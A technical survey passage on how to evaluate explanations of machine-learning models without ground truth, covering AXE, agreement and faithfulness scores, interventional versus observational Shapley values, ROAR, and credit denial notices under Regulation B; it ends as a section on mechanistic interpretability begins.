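Comparing explanations across many accurate models reveals little about whether the explanation of any one model is right. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), a score for judging whether an explanation of a single model is right. AXE needs no reference answer and assumes that different models should generally have different explanations.

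### Three principles

Rawal and colleagues want any score for explanations of individual predictions to follow three principles:

- **Local contextualization:** explanations should depend on the input, so a score should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
- **Model relativism:** explanations should depend on the model, so a score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
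- **On-manifold evaluation:** a score should stay the same if the model's behaviour changes only on unrealistic inputs. The "manifold" is the region of input space where real data lie.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) state model relativism more strongly in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They say that if two models make similar predictions through different internal mechanisms, a score should favour different explanations for them. This is the opposite of rewarding agreement between architectures, and similar to the idea behind the weight-randomisation test.

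Model relativism and on-manifold evaluation can conflict. The earlier models $f(x) = x_1$ (ears) and $g(x) = x_2$ (whiskers) use different features, so model relativism requires different explanations. But their outputs differ only on inputs that never occur in the data, so on-manifold evaluation requires the same explanation for both.

### Six agreement scores as measures of quality

Rawal and colleagues developed AXE partly as an alternative to six scores from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). Those scores were meant to measure how much two explainers disagree about one prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement, and all but one thought that the importance values of different explainers are not directly comparable. The scores therefore use only ranks and signs.

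| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $n$ features that the two explanations have in common |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same rank |
| Sign agreement | Share that also have the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that have the same rank and sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order |

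*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) turned measures of agreement between two explanations into measures of quality by replacing one of the explanations with a reference answer. For logistic regression, the reference is the model's coefficients. On a dataset of home-equity loans, gradient maps scored 1.000 on all six measures. SHAP scored 0.195 on feature agreement, barely above the 0.149 for random numbers.

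These results follow from using the coefficients of a logistic regression as the reference. The coefficients are the gradient of the model's logit, so when the benchmark scores the gradient method, it compares the gradient with itself. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the standard SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. A feature with a large coefficient therefore gets a SHAP value of zero when it equals its average. This value correctly describes the feature's contribution relative to its average, but it lowers SHAP's score because the benchmark compares it with the coefficient.

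Rawal and colleagues object that the scores are also too coarse to separate models. They compare two linear models, $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2$. The first coefficient is 2.3 times the second in one model and 1.7 times in the other. Any explanation that gives both features positive importance, and gives more to $x_1$, matches both sets of coefficients in rank and sign, so it gets the same six scores for both models. It would also get the same scores if the coefficients were (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98).

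The scores still depend on the model, since coefficients of (0.3, 0.7) would reverse how they rank the explanations. They satisfy the 2025 wording of model relativism but not the stricter 2026 wording. A reference that people draw by hand on a photograph violates model relativism more clearly, because it is the same for every model.

### How AXE works

AXE measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. The tester chooses a number of features $n$ and a number of neighbours $k$, and for each input:

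1. takes the $n$ features with the largest absolute importance in that input's explanation;
2. ignores all the other features in the dataset;
3. finds the $k$ inputs that are nearest on the chosen features;
4. predicts the model's output for the input from the model's outputs for those neighbours.

The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction matches the model's actual output. The tester can avoid choosing $n$ by repeating the procedure for every $n$ and using the area under the resulting curve.

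Suppose a model outputs 1 when $x_1 > 5$ and 0 otherwise, and the dataset has six inputs. With $n = 1$ and $k = 1$, the neighbours are as follows.

| Input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model's output | Nearest on $x_1$ (output) | Nearest on $x_2$ (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | B (0) | B (0) |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | A (0) | A (0) |
| C | 4 | 6 | 0 | B (0) | D (1) |
| D | 7 | 5 | 1 | E (1) | C (0) |
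| E | 8 | 8 | 1 | D (1) | C (0) |
| F | 10 | 11 | 1 | E (1) | E (1) |

Explanations that rank $x_1$ first for every input score 6/6, and explanations that rank $x_2$ first score 3/6. The example excludes each input from its own set of neighbours. The published algorithm does not specify this step, but without it every explanation would score 100% at $k = 1$, because each input would be its own nearest neighbour.

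AXE keeps even less of an explanation than the agreement scores do. It uses only the order of the absolute values, so reversing every sign leaves the score unchanged. It also does no better on the two linear models. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, each model outputs 1 when its sum is positive, and there are plenty of data and neighbours. Then AXE with $n = 1$ gives these scores:

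| Feature ranked first | Coefficients (0.7, 0.3) | Coefficients (0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 87% | 83% |
| $x_2$ | 63% | 67% |

The numbers differ between the models, but the same explanation scores best for both. With $n = 2$, every explanation gets the same score because both features are always included.

A score that uses the sizes of the effects can tell these models apart. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) adds up the feature effects that an explanation describes and measures how much of the variation in the model's output the sum reproduces. For the model $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, the correct effects score 1.00 and those of the other model score 0.93. The method fits only an overall level, because a fitted predictor may recover information that the explanation did not contain. The paper raises this objection to an earlier method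 that trains a student model, but it also applies to AXE's nearest-neighbour step.

### Models that hide their use of a protected attribute

The main experiment tests whether AXE can expose misleading explanations. It uses models whose predictions for real people depend only on race or gender, but which behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. These explainers then rank a harmless feature, the foil, as the most important. Rawal and colleagues tested ten such models on three datasets about credit and crime. They wrote the candidate explanations by hand, ranking the protected attribute first in some and a foil or another feature first in others.

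They compared AXE with two scores based on perturbation. PGI measures how much the model's output changes when the tester perturbs the features an explanation ranks highest, and PGU does the same for the lowest-ranked features. A score succeeds if it gives a higher rating to the protected attribute than to every foil.

| Score | Models on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 |
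| PGU | 3 of 10 |

AXE scored explanations 0.96–1.00 when they ranked the protected attribute first and 0.68–0.77 when they ranked a foil first. The manipulation cannot affect AXE because AXE never runs the model on artificial inputs. This is an advantage for an auditor who suspects deception.

The task was otherwise easy because each model's output for real people depended on one attribute, so people who shared that attribute almost always had the same output. The foils predicted the output much less accurately. A harder test would use a foil that closely tracks the protected attribute, such as a postcode in a segregated city. AXE would then give the false explanation nearly the same score as the true one.

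In a second experiment, Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with the eight earlier scores on OpenXAI's datasets and explainers. They report that none of the earlier scores reliably separated random explanations from real ones, and that PGI and PGU ranked random explanations especially high. In the logistic-regression results that Agarwal and colleagues published for two of the same datasets, however, random explanations came last on both PGI and PGU. Rawal and colleagues averaged over all values of $n$, which may explain the difference.

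### Full marks for a feature the model ignores

Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the model uses only $x_1$. Every input has the same neighbours on either feature, so an explanation gets the same AXE score whether it ranks $x_1$ or $x_2$ first. If $x_2$ is only a close copy, as in the earlier example of correlated features, and the model outputs 1 when $x_1 > 0$, an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first still scores about 97%.

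An explanation can even score higher for ranking an unused feature first than for ranking a feature that the model uses first. Suppose a lender's model adds an applicant's two salaries and approves the loan if the total is above average. The dataset also contains the total as a separate feature, which the model doesn't use. If the salaries are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then AXE with $n = 1$ gives 100% to an explanation that ranks the total first and 75% to one that ranks either salary first.

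An explainer could also get a high score by searching for features that happen to work. For each input, it would try features one at a time until it found one on which the input's nearest neighbours had the same output as the input. If the two outputs are equally common, an irrelevant feature passes about half the time. With ten independent irrelevant features, at least one passes for $1 - 2^{-10} = 99.9\%$ of inputs. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had warned that an explainer can encode the prediction in its choice of features. Rawal and colleagues similarly object that an explainer designed to optimise a perturbation score will do best on it by definition.

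All these cases have the same cause. AXE depends only on the dataset $X$, the model's outputs and the explanations $E$, so for any two models $m$ and $m'$

$$m(x) = m'(x) \text{ for all } x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; \text{AXE}(E; m) = \text{AXE}(E; m')$$

The ears model and the whiskers model therefore get the same AXE score for any set of explanations. AXE follows on-manifold evaluation where it conflicts with model relativism. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which describes an explainer with no access to the model, acknowledges that such an explainer can be faithful only to the data.

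### True to the model or true to the data

Defenders of AXE can reply that nothing in real data distinguishes the two models. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about SHAP. If features satisfy a constraint such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, anyone can add a multiple of $x_1 - x_2$ to a model's formula without changing its output on any real input. Frye and colleagues conclude that the formula can be misleading and that all these versions should get the same explanation.

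The disagreement arises because SHAP has to compute the model's output when only some features are known. Let $S$ be the set of known features. There are two common ways to fill in the rest:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The interventional version draws the unknown features $X_{\bar S}$ without regard to the known ones, which can create unrealistic inputs. The observational version draws only values that are plausible given the known features. For $f(x) = x_1$, with $x_2$ a copy of $x_1$, an average of 0 and the input $(1, 1)$, the values are:

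| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives attributions of $(1, 0)$ for the interventional version and $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ for the observational one.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use causal theory to defend the interventional version. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also objects to crediting an unused feature and proposes a compromise that limits the interventions to realistic inputs. Frye and colleagues reported evidence for the observational version from a test of outlier detection on artificial data, in which five of 20 features make an input an outlier. Interventional values failed to rank those five features highest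 in about a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds with the most noise. Observational values failed far less often.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to reduce its formal dependence on sex. The adjusted network gave the same predictions for 98.5% of people. Its interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values stayed similar.

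In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was not. That nonzero value is misleading as a description of the model's formula, but it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on an attribute its designers left out.

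Two further experiments illustrate the two purposes. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants changed their highest-ranked features to the average, and their predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was certain in advance because, in a linear model, setting feature $i$ to its average changes the output by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the feature's interventional value.

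The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Chen and colleagues first fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did. But the interventional ranking did about as well when they explained an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

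AXE is true to the data in this sense, despite its principle of model relativism. It suits an auditor who asks whether decisions correlate with race, but not an engineer who needs to know which input the model uses. Chen and colleagues think most applications need explanations that are true to the model.

The reply that the models are indistinguishable is also true only for the data at hand, because the models would give different outputs for an input with ears but no whiskers.

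The choice also limits what a ranking can achieve. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the copy example, interventional values rank $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other, so the ranking is unstable. Observational values are the same for both models but tie the two features, so the ranking is incomplete.

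### Metamorphic testing with the Rashomon set

Software testers often cannot know the correct output of a program, so they check whether several outputs stand in the right relation to one another. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for $x$ and $\pi - x$. This is called metamorphic testing. In June 2026, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied the idea to explanations of equally accurate models. They propose five relations:

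1. Shifting a feature with a larger attribution changes the output more than shifting one with a smaller attribution.
2. If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction.
3. If two models have different top features, each model is more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is.
4. Shifting a feature with almost no attribution changes neither the output nor the explanation much.
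5. The effects of shifting the top two features have about the same ratio as their attributions.

Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, California house prices and wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They explained 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME. The table shows how often each relation failed. For relation 1, they compared only the highest- and lowest-ranked features.

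| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Larger attribution, larger effect | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| 2. Same top feature, same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| 3. Different top features, different sensitivity | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| 4. No attribution, little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 5. Proportional effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

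The failures of relation 3 are the most relevant to the Rashomon effect. The relation requires two conditions, one for each model. If the explanations were unrelated to the models' sensitivities, each condition would hold about half the time and both about a quarter of the time, so the relation would fail in about 75% of cases. The observed failure rates are close to that. Spieker and colleagues suggest that differences between explanations are often artifacts of the explainer. Alternatively, the models may have different top features mainly when two features are almost equally important. SHAP's top features differed in only 10–12% of comparisons, and in near-ties a small error can reverse the order.

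The relations also assume that an attribution measures sensitivity, but SHAP values do not. For example, if the model is $2x_1 + x_2$, the feature averages are zero and the input is $(0, 3)$, the exact SHAP values are 0 and 3. Shifting $x_1$ by 1 changes the output by 2, and shifting $x_2$ by 1 changes it by 1, so the correct explanation fails relations 1 and 4. LIME's coefficients are closer to sensitivities, which may be why LIME did at least as well as SHAP on relations 1, 4 and 5.

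Relation 2 assumes that good models respond to a shared top feature in the same direction. In the credit study by Brunet and colleagues, equally accurate networks sometimes gave an important feature opposite signs. If that feature were the top feature in both networks, accurate explanations of them would fail the relation.

Metamorphic testing can detect the error that AXE misses. When the model uses only $x_1$, shifting $x_2$ alone doesn't change its output, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first fails relation 1. But this shift also breaks the link between the two features, producing the kind of unrealistic input that on-manifold evaluation excludes. A model that behaves differently on such inputs could make these tests give wrong results, as one did with PGI.

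The experiment also covered a narrow range of models. The 85 candidates included neural networks, but none was accurate enough to enter either set. All 16 models for house prices were versions of boosting, which builds a model by adding many small decision trees. On the wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly all 27 models. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether that feature dominates every model or LIME hides differences between them.

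## Faithfulness scores that disagree: the case of credit denial notices

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must tell the applicant its "principal reasons". Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and a federal rule called Regulation B implements it. Under the rule's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats this as a legal requirement of faithfulness.

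The notices discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and they help applicants correct errors or improve their record. They serve neither purpose if the stated reasons are not the ones the model used. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, confirmed that the duty to give reasons applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains in force.

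An auditor who wants to check a notice therefore needs a faithfulness score. Researchers have proposed many, and the same notice can score well on one and badly on another.

### Three scores

Let $s(x)$ be the strength of a model's case for refusing applicant $x$, such as the predicted probability of default. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two scores for a rationale $R$, which is a set of features offered as the explanation:

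$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the features in $R$, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. High comprehensiveness means that removing the stated reasons substantially lowers the predicted probability of refusal. Low sufficiency means that the stated reasons alone preserve most of that probability, so a lower score is better. The fidelity score of Pope and colleagues is a version of comprehensiveness that uses accuracy instead of probability.

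Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, score the attribution values themselves. An attribution map $\phi$ implies a prediction: if the input changes by $I$, the output should change by $I^{\top}\phi$. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so again lower is better:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

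The tester chooses which changes $I$ to try, and that choice determines which explainer does best. Yeh and colleagues prove the following results. In the last three rows, each value in the map must first be multiplied by the change in its feature.

| Changes the tester tries | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient |
| One feature set to zero | Occlusion |
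| Groups of features set to zero, with the weights used in SHAP | Shapley values |
| All features moved to a baseline at once | Any whose values add up to the change in output, such as integrated gradients |

A tester who compares explainers by infidelity has therefore partly chosen the winner in advance.

### Opposite verdicts on one applicant

Suppose a lender's model uses three warning signs, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: a short credit history ($h$), heavy use of available credit ($u$) and a missed payment ($m$). The predicted probability of default is

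$$s = 0.1 + 0.5\,h\,u + 0.3\,m$$

A short credit history counts against an applicant only when combined with heavy credit use. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant with all three signs scores 0.9, and removing a feature means setting it to 0.

Explanation A consists of Shapley values, which split the joint effect of history and credit use equally, giving 0.25 to each, and give 0.30 to the missed payment. Explanation B scores each sign by how much $s$ falls when only that sign is removed, which gives 0.50 for history, 0.50 for credit use and 0.30 for the missed payment. If history is listed before credit use in a tie, a notice with one reason lists the missed payment under A and the short history under B. A notice with two reasons adds the short history under A and the heavy credit use under B.

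| Score | A | B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one feature removed at a time | 0.042 | 0 | B |
| Infidelity, all features removed at once | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Comprehensiveness, one reason | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |
| Sufficiency, one reason | 0.5 | 0.8 | A |
| Comprehensiveness, two reasons | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| Sufficiency, two reasons | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give conflicting results regardless of whether the notice gives one reason or two. Each of the three scores also gives the opposite result when the tester changes a setting. Measurement error does not explain these differences, because the model is fully known and the arithmetic is exact.

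Both one-reason notices have some merit. Clearing the missed payment would lower $s$ only to 0.6, and the lender would still refuse, while a longer history would lower it to 0.4, and the lender would approve. But a short history alone gives a score of 0.1, the same as no warning signs.

Shanklin and colleagues prove with a four-feature model that each pair of these scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders. The scores can also disagree on trained networks. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by their attention weights in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. This ranking did slightly better than a random one on comprehensiveness (0.105 versus 0.081) but clearly worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 versus 0.487).

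### Three choices inside every score

Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness score by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,\big]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ the rule for judging a response, and $\mathcal{A}$ the way of combining the results. They rewrite eight published scores in this form, and the rewritten versions rank explanations exactly as the originals do.

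For infidelity, the comparisons are the chosen changes $I$, the judgement is the negative squared error, and the combination is an average. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, with the input that lacks the stated reasons, and the judgement is how far $s$ falls. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a common deletion score, uses the same judgement but more comparisons, removing the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on.

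The eight scores fall into three groups. Some test whether attribution values predict the size of the model's response, some test whether the model depends on the highlighted features, and the rest test whether those features alone are enough to support the output.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" is incomplete. A faithful explanation is an accurate one, but a list of reasons can't be judged accurate until it is clear what the list claims. "We refused you because of a missed payment" could mean that the case for refusal would have been weaker without the missed payment, or that the missed payment would have been enough by itself. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. On this view, the auditor should choose the score based on what the explanation is for.

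### One bank's procedure

Shanklin and colleagues apply the framework to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022, and for which the company later filed a patent application. It works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or hypothetical, as a reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds of default between the refused applicant and the reference among the factors.
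4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

This is equivalent to ranking possible notices by a correlation. The tester replaces random groups of factors with the reference values and checks whether $s$ falls further when a group contains more of the factors in the notice. The choice of reference values and the treatment of factors that act together both need justification.

The reason stated in a denial notice can change with the reference applicant used for comparison. Suppose each percentage point of credit use adds 0.05 to the log-odds of default and each year of credit history subtracts 0.3. An applicant uses 90% of the available credit and has a two-year history. If the reference applicant uses 60% and has a three-year history, credit use contributes 1.5 to the difference in log-odds and history contributes 0.3, so credit use is the main reason. If the reference applicant uses 20%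 and has a 15-year history, credit use contributes 3.5 and history contributes 3.9, so history becomes the main reason.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant who only just qualified, because a notice should explain the refusal by showing where the application fell short of approval. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. One example in the official interpretation of Regulation B supports them by comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Another example uses the average of all applicants, so the rule seems to permit a looser comparison too.

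They find no such justification for how the procedure treats joint effects. In their example, a short history and heavy credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, a delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values for history and credit use are 2 each, so a two-reason notice lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the history or the credit use alone would remove the full 4. If the credit-use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

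Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so both factors score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, along with the justification for the procedure's other two components. The rule's examples offer little help because they compare an applicant with others one factor at a time. The choice between Shapley values and individual corrections matters only for models with interactions, because in a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, the two methods give the same answer for any reference.

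### What happens when features disappear

Like deletion tests, every score so far runs the model on altered inputs that may be unrealistic. For example, changing an applicant's total debt but not the monthly repayments can describe a person who could not exist. AXE avoids this by comparing real people, but it can give a perfect score to a feature that the model ignores.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious the problem is for photographs by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore kept enough information to classify most of them, and most of the fall came from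 their being unlike the photographs the first network was trained on.

Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels that an explainer ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy means the removed pixels carried information the network could not recover from the rest. By this test, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels on three datasets. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

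Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, to show the advantage of retraining. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly and the ranking looked good, but when they retrained it, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

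Nauta and colleagues pointed out a drawback: the maps explain the original network, not the retrained one. If a correct map ranks the ears first and ROAR removes them, the new network can learn to use the whiskers instead without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, and recommend testing at several levels of removal. Such tests can show that a group of features is redundant, but not which of them the original network used.

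Retraining also introduces errors. The shape of the removed area can reveal the class, for example when an explainer selects exactly the pixels of an object and removing them leaves its silhouette. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR favours blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives an example in which smoothing an explainer's maps was enough to match the ROAR results of better-scoring methods.

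In molecular graphs, the atoms left behind when bonds are removed can also be informative. *On Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* retrained networks on only the few edges that explainers ranked highest. On a dataset of mutagenic compounds, accuracy was 65% when atoms that had lost all their bonds stayed in the graph and 17% when they were removed, so much of the edges' apparent success came from these isolated atoms. The paper recommends drawing conclusions only when the retrained network succeeds, because a failure may have other causes, such as difficulty in training.

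### Removing less

Another approach is to remove only a small part of the explanation. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) tested this on four graph datasets in which a known pattern determines the label. They damaged the correct explanation by varying amounts and checked whether a score ranked the less damaged versions higher. Scores based on deleting the whole explanation gave nearly the right order in only three of eight combinations of dataset and network, while scores based on deleting a random 10% of its edges gave the right or nearly right order in seven.

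In the remaining combination, both scores exactly reversed the correct order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network had not learned the task well. If so, the network may not have used the planted pattern, and the scores may not have been wrong to differ from it.

A year later, the same group's *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combined partial removal with some extra training. The tester fine-tunes one copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing, then uses that copy to judge every explainer. The test removes random parts of the explanation, but never a larger share of the input than was missing in training. Because the training masks do not depend on any explainer, they cannot leak the class through an explainer's choice of pixels.

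Zheng and colleagues checked the score by replacing a growing share of an explanation with noise, which gives a series of explanations whose correct order is known. The table shows how well four scores recovered that order for two explainers of a ResNet image classifier. The numbers are correlations, with signs set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse.

| Score | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
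|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Partial deletion only | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the noisiest Grad-CAM maps as the best, and even F-Fidelity only partly recovered the correct order. When the test kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, all four scores recovered the order perfectly. The experiment compares only better and worse versions of one explainer's maps, so it does not show that F-Fidelity can rank different explainers correctly.

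The fine-tuned copy is still a different network. Fine-tuning with random parts of the input missing trains it to work without any single feature, so if the original network relied on the ears, the copy may learn to use the whiskers as well. This is a serious limitation for a credit notice, because the rule concerns the model that made the decision.

### Testing the scores themselves

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology, where a questionnaire has to give consistent results to be trusted. They used four explainers, an edge detector as a control, and a network that classifies small photographs with 86% accuracy.

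They first asked whether a score ranks the explainers in the same order on every image, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha for any score was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank.

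A low alpha is not conclusive, because one explainer may really be better on some images and worse on others. Scores that change with small details of the test are harder to justify. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradient × input scored best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, but SHAP scored best if they used random colours.

Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking and gave the edge detector the best score. An edge detector assigns low importance to large plain areas, and recolouring those areas removes little that the network needs. Tomsett and colleagues caution that they studied one network and one task, so their results show only that scores can be unreliable.

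*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of these tests, notes that a reliable score need not be valid. A score that ranked explainers alphabetically would have an alpha of 1. MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, tests whether a score resists minor noise, as it should, and whether it reacts when randomness destroys the explanation, which the alphabetical score would not do.

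### Open choices or bad measurements?

Some researchers conclude from such results that the scores are unfit for use. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study that found some fidelity scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and another in which researchers doubt that faithfulness is a sensible goal for graph networks at all. Shanklin and colleagues themselves think the scores mostly measure different things, so better measurement would not make the scores agree.

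The three-feature example supports them, since comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree there without any error. The reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found may partly be the same kind of disagreement, because removing important pixels first tests whether the network depends on them, while removing unimportant pixels first tests whether the remaining ones are enough for the prediction.

But this doesn't explain why the ranking should depend on the replacement colour. Grey pixels and randomly coloured pixels are both stand-ins for a missing pixel, and hardly anyone wants to know how a network responds to one rather than the other. If they give different rankings, at least one is a poor measure of what the tester wanted to know. But a lender can give a reason for comparing an applicant with someone who barely qualified. Shanklin and colleagues accept that, depending on the setting, the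 choice of replacement value can affect either what the score means or how well it measures what the tester wants to know.

Their framework also does not separate good scores from bad ones by itself. Its conditions are formal, so a score that rewards an edge detector can satisfy them as easily as a better score can. An auditor would still need to justify the choices and then test the resulting score for reliability.

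### Two accurate models, two sets of reasons

Even a well-chosen faithfulness score applies to only one model at a time. For example, missed payments and debts sent to a collection agency may reliably occur together. Suppose one lender's model uses only the missed payments, another's uses only the collections, and both refuse the same applicant. "You missed payments" would then be a true reason only at the first lender.

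The credit networks that Brunet and colleagues trained often differed in this way. Graph networks provide similar, though indirect, evidence. *On Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* took the edges that Grad-CAM ranked highest for one design, then retrained that design and a second one on them. The second design learned much more from those edges than the first, which they were supposed to explain.

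Under Regulation B, the reasons in the notice must come from the model the lender used, even if an equally accurate model would have given different ones. This rules out some otherwise sensible precautions, such as Laberge and colleagues' method of keeping only the statements on which all good models agree. A notice written that way could omit a factor that weighed heavily in the actual decision.

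The rule also leaves the lender free to choose among equally accurate models, and that choice determines which reasons applicants receive. A lender could pick the model whose reasons sound most innocuous and still send perfectly faithful notices.

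## Explanations of internal mechanisms: circuits and sparse autoencoder features

Knowing which model is being explained does not always determine the explanation, because one network can have several incompatible explanations that all pass the same tests. This happens even in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to find the algorithm inside a network instead of scoring the importance of its inputs. They can read every weight and overwrite any activation (the output of a unit for a given input), so they have much more evidence than a tester who only alters inputs.

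### Circuits and causal abstraction

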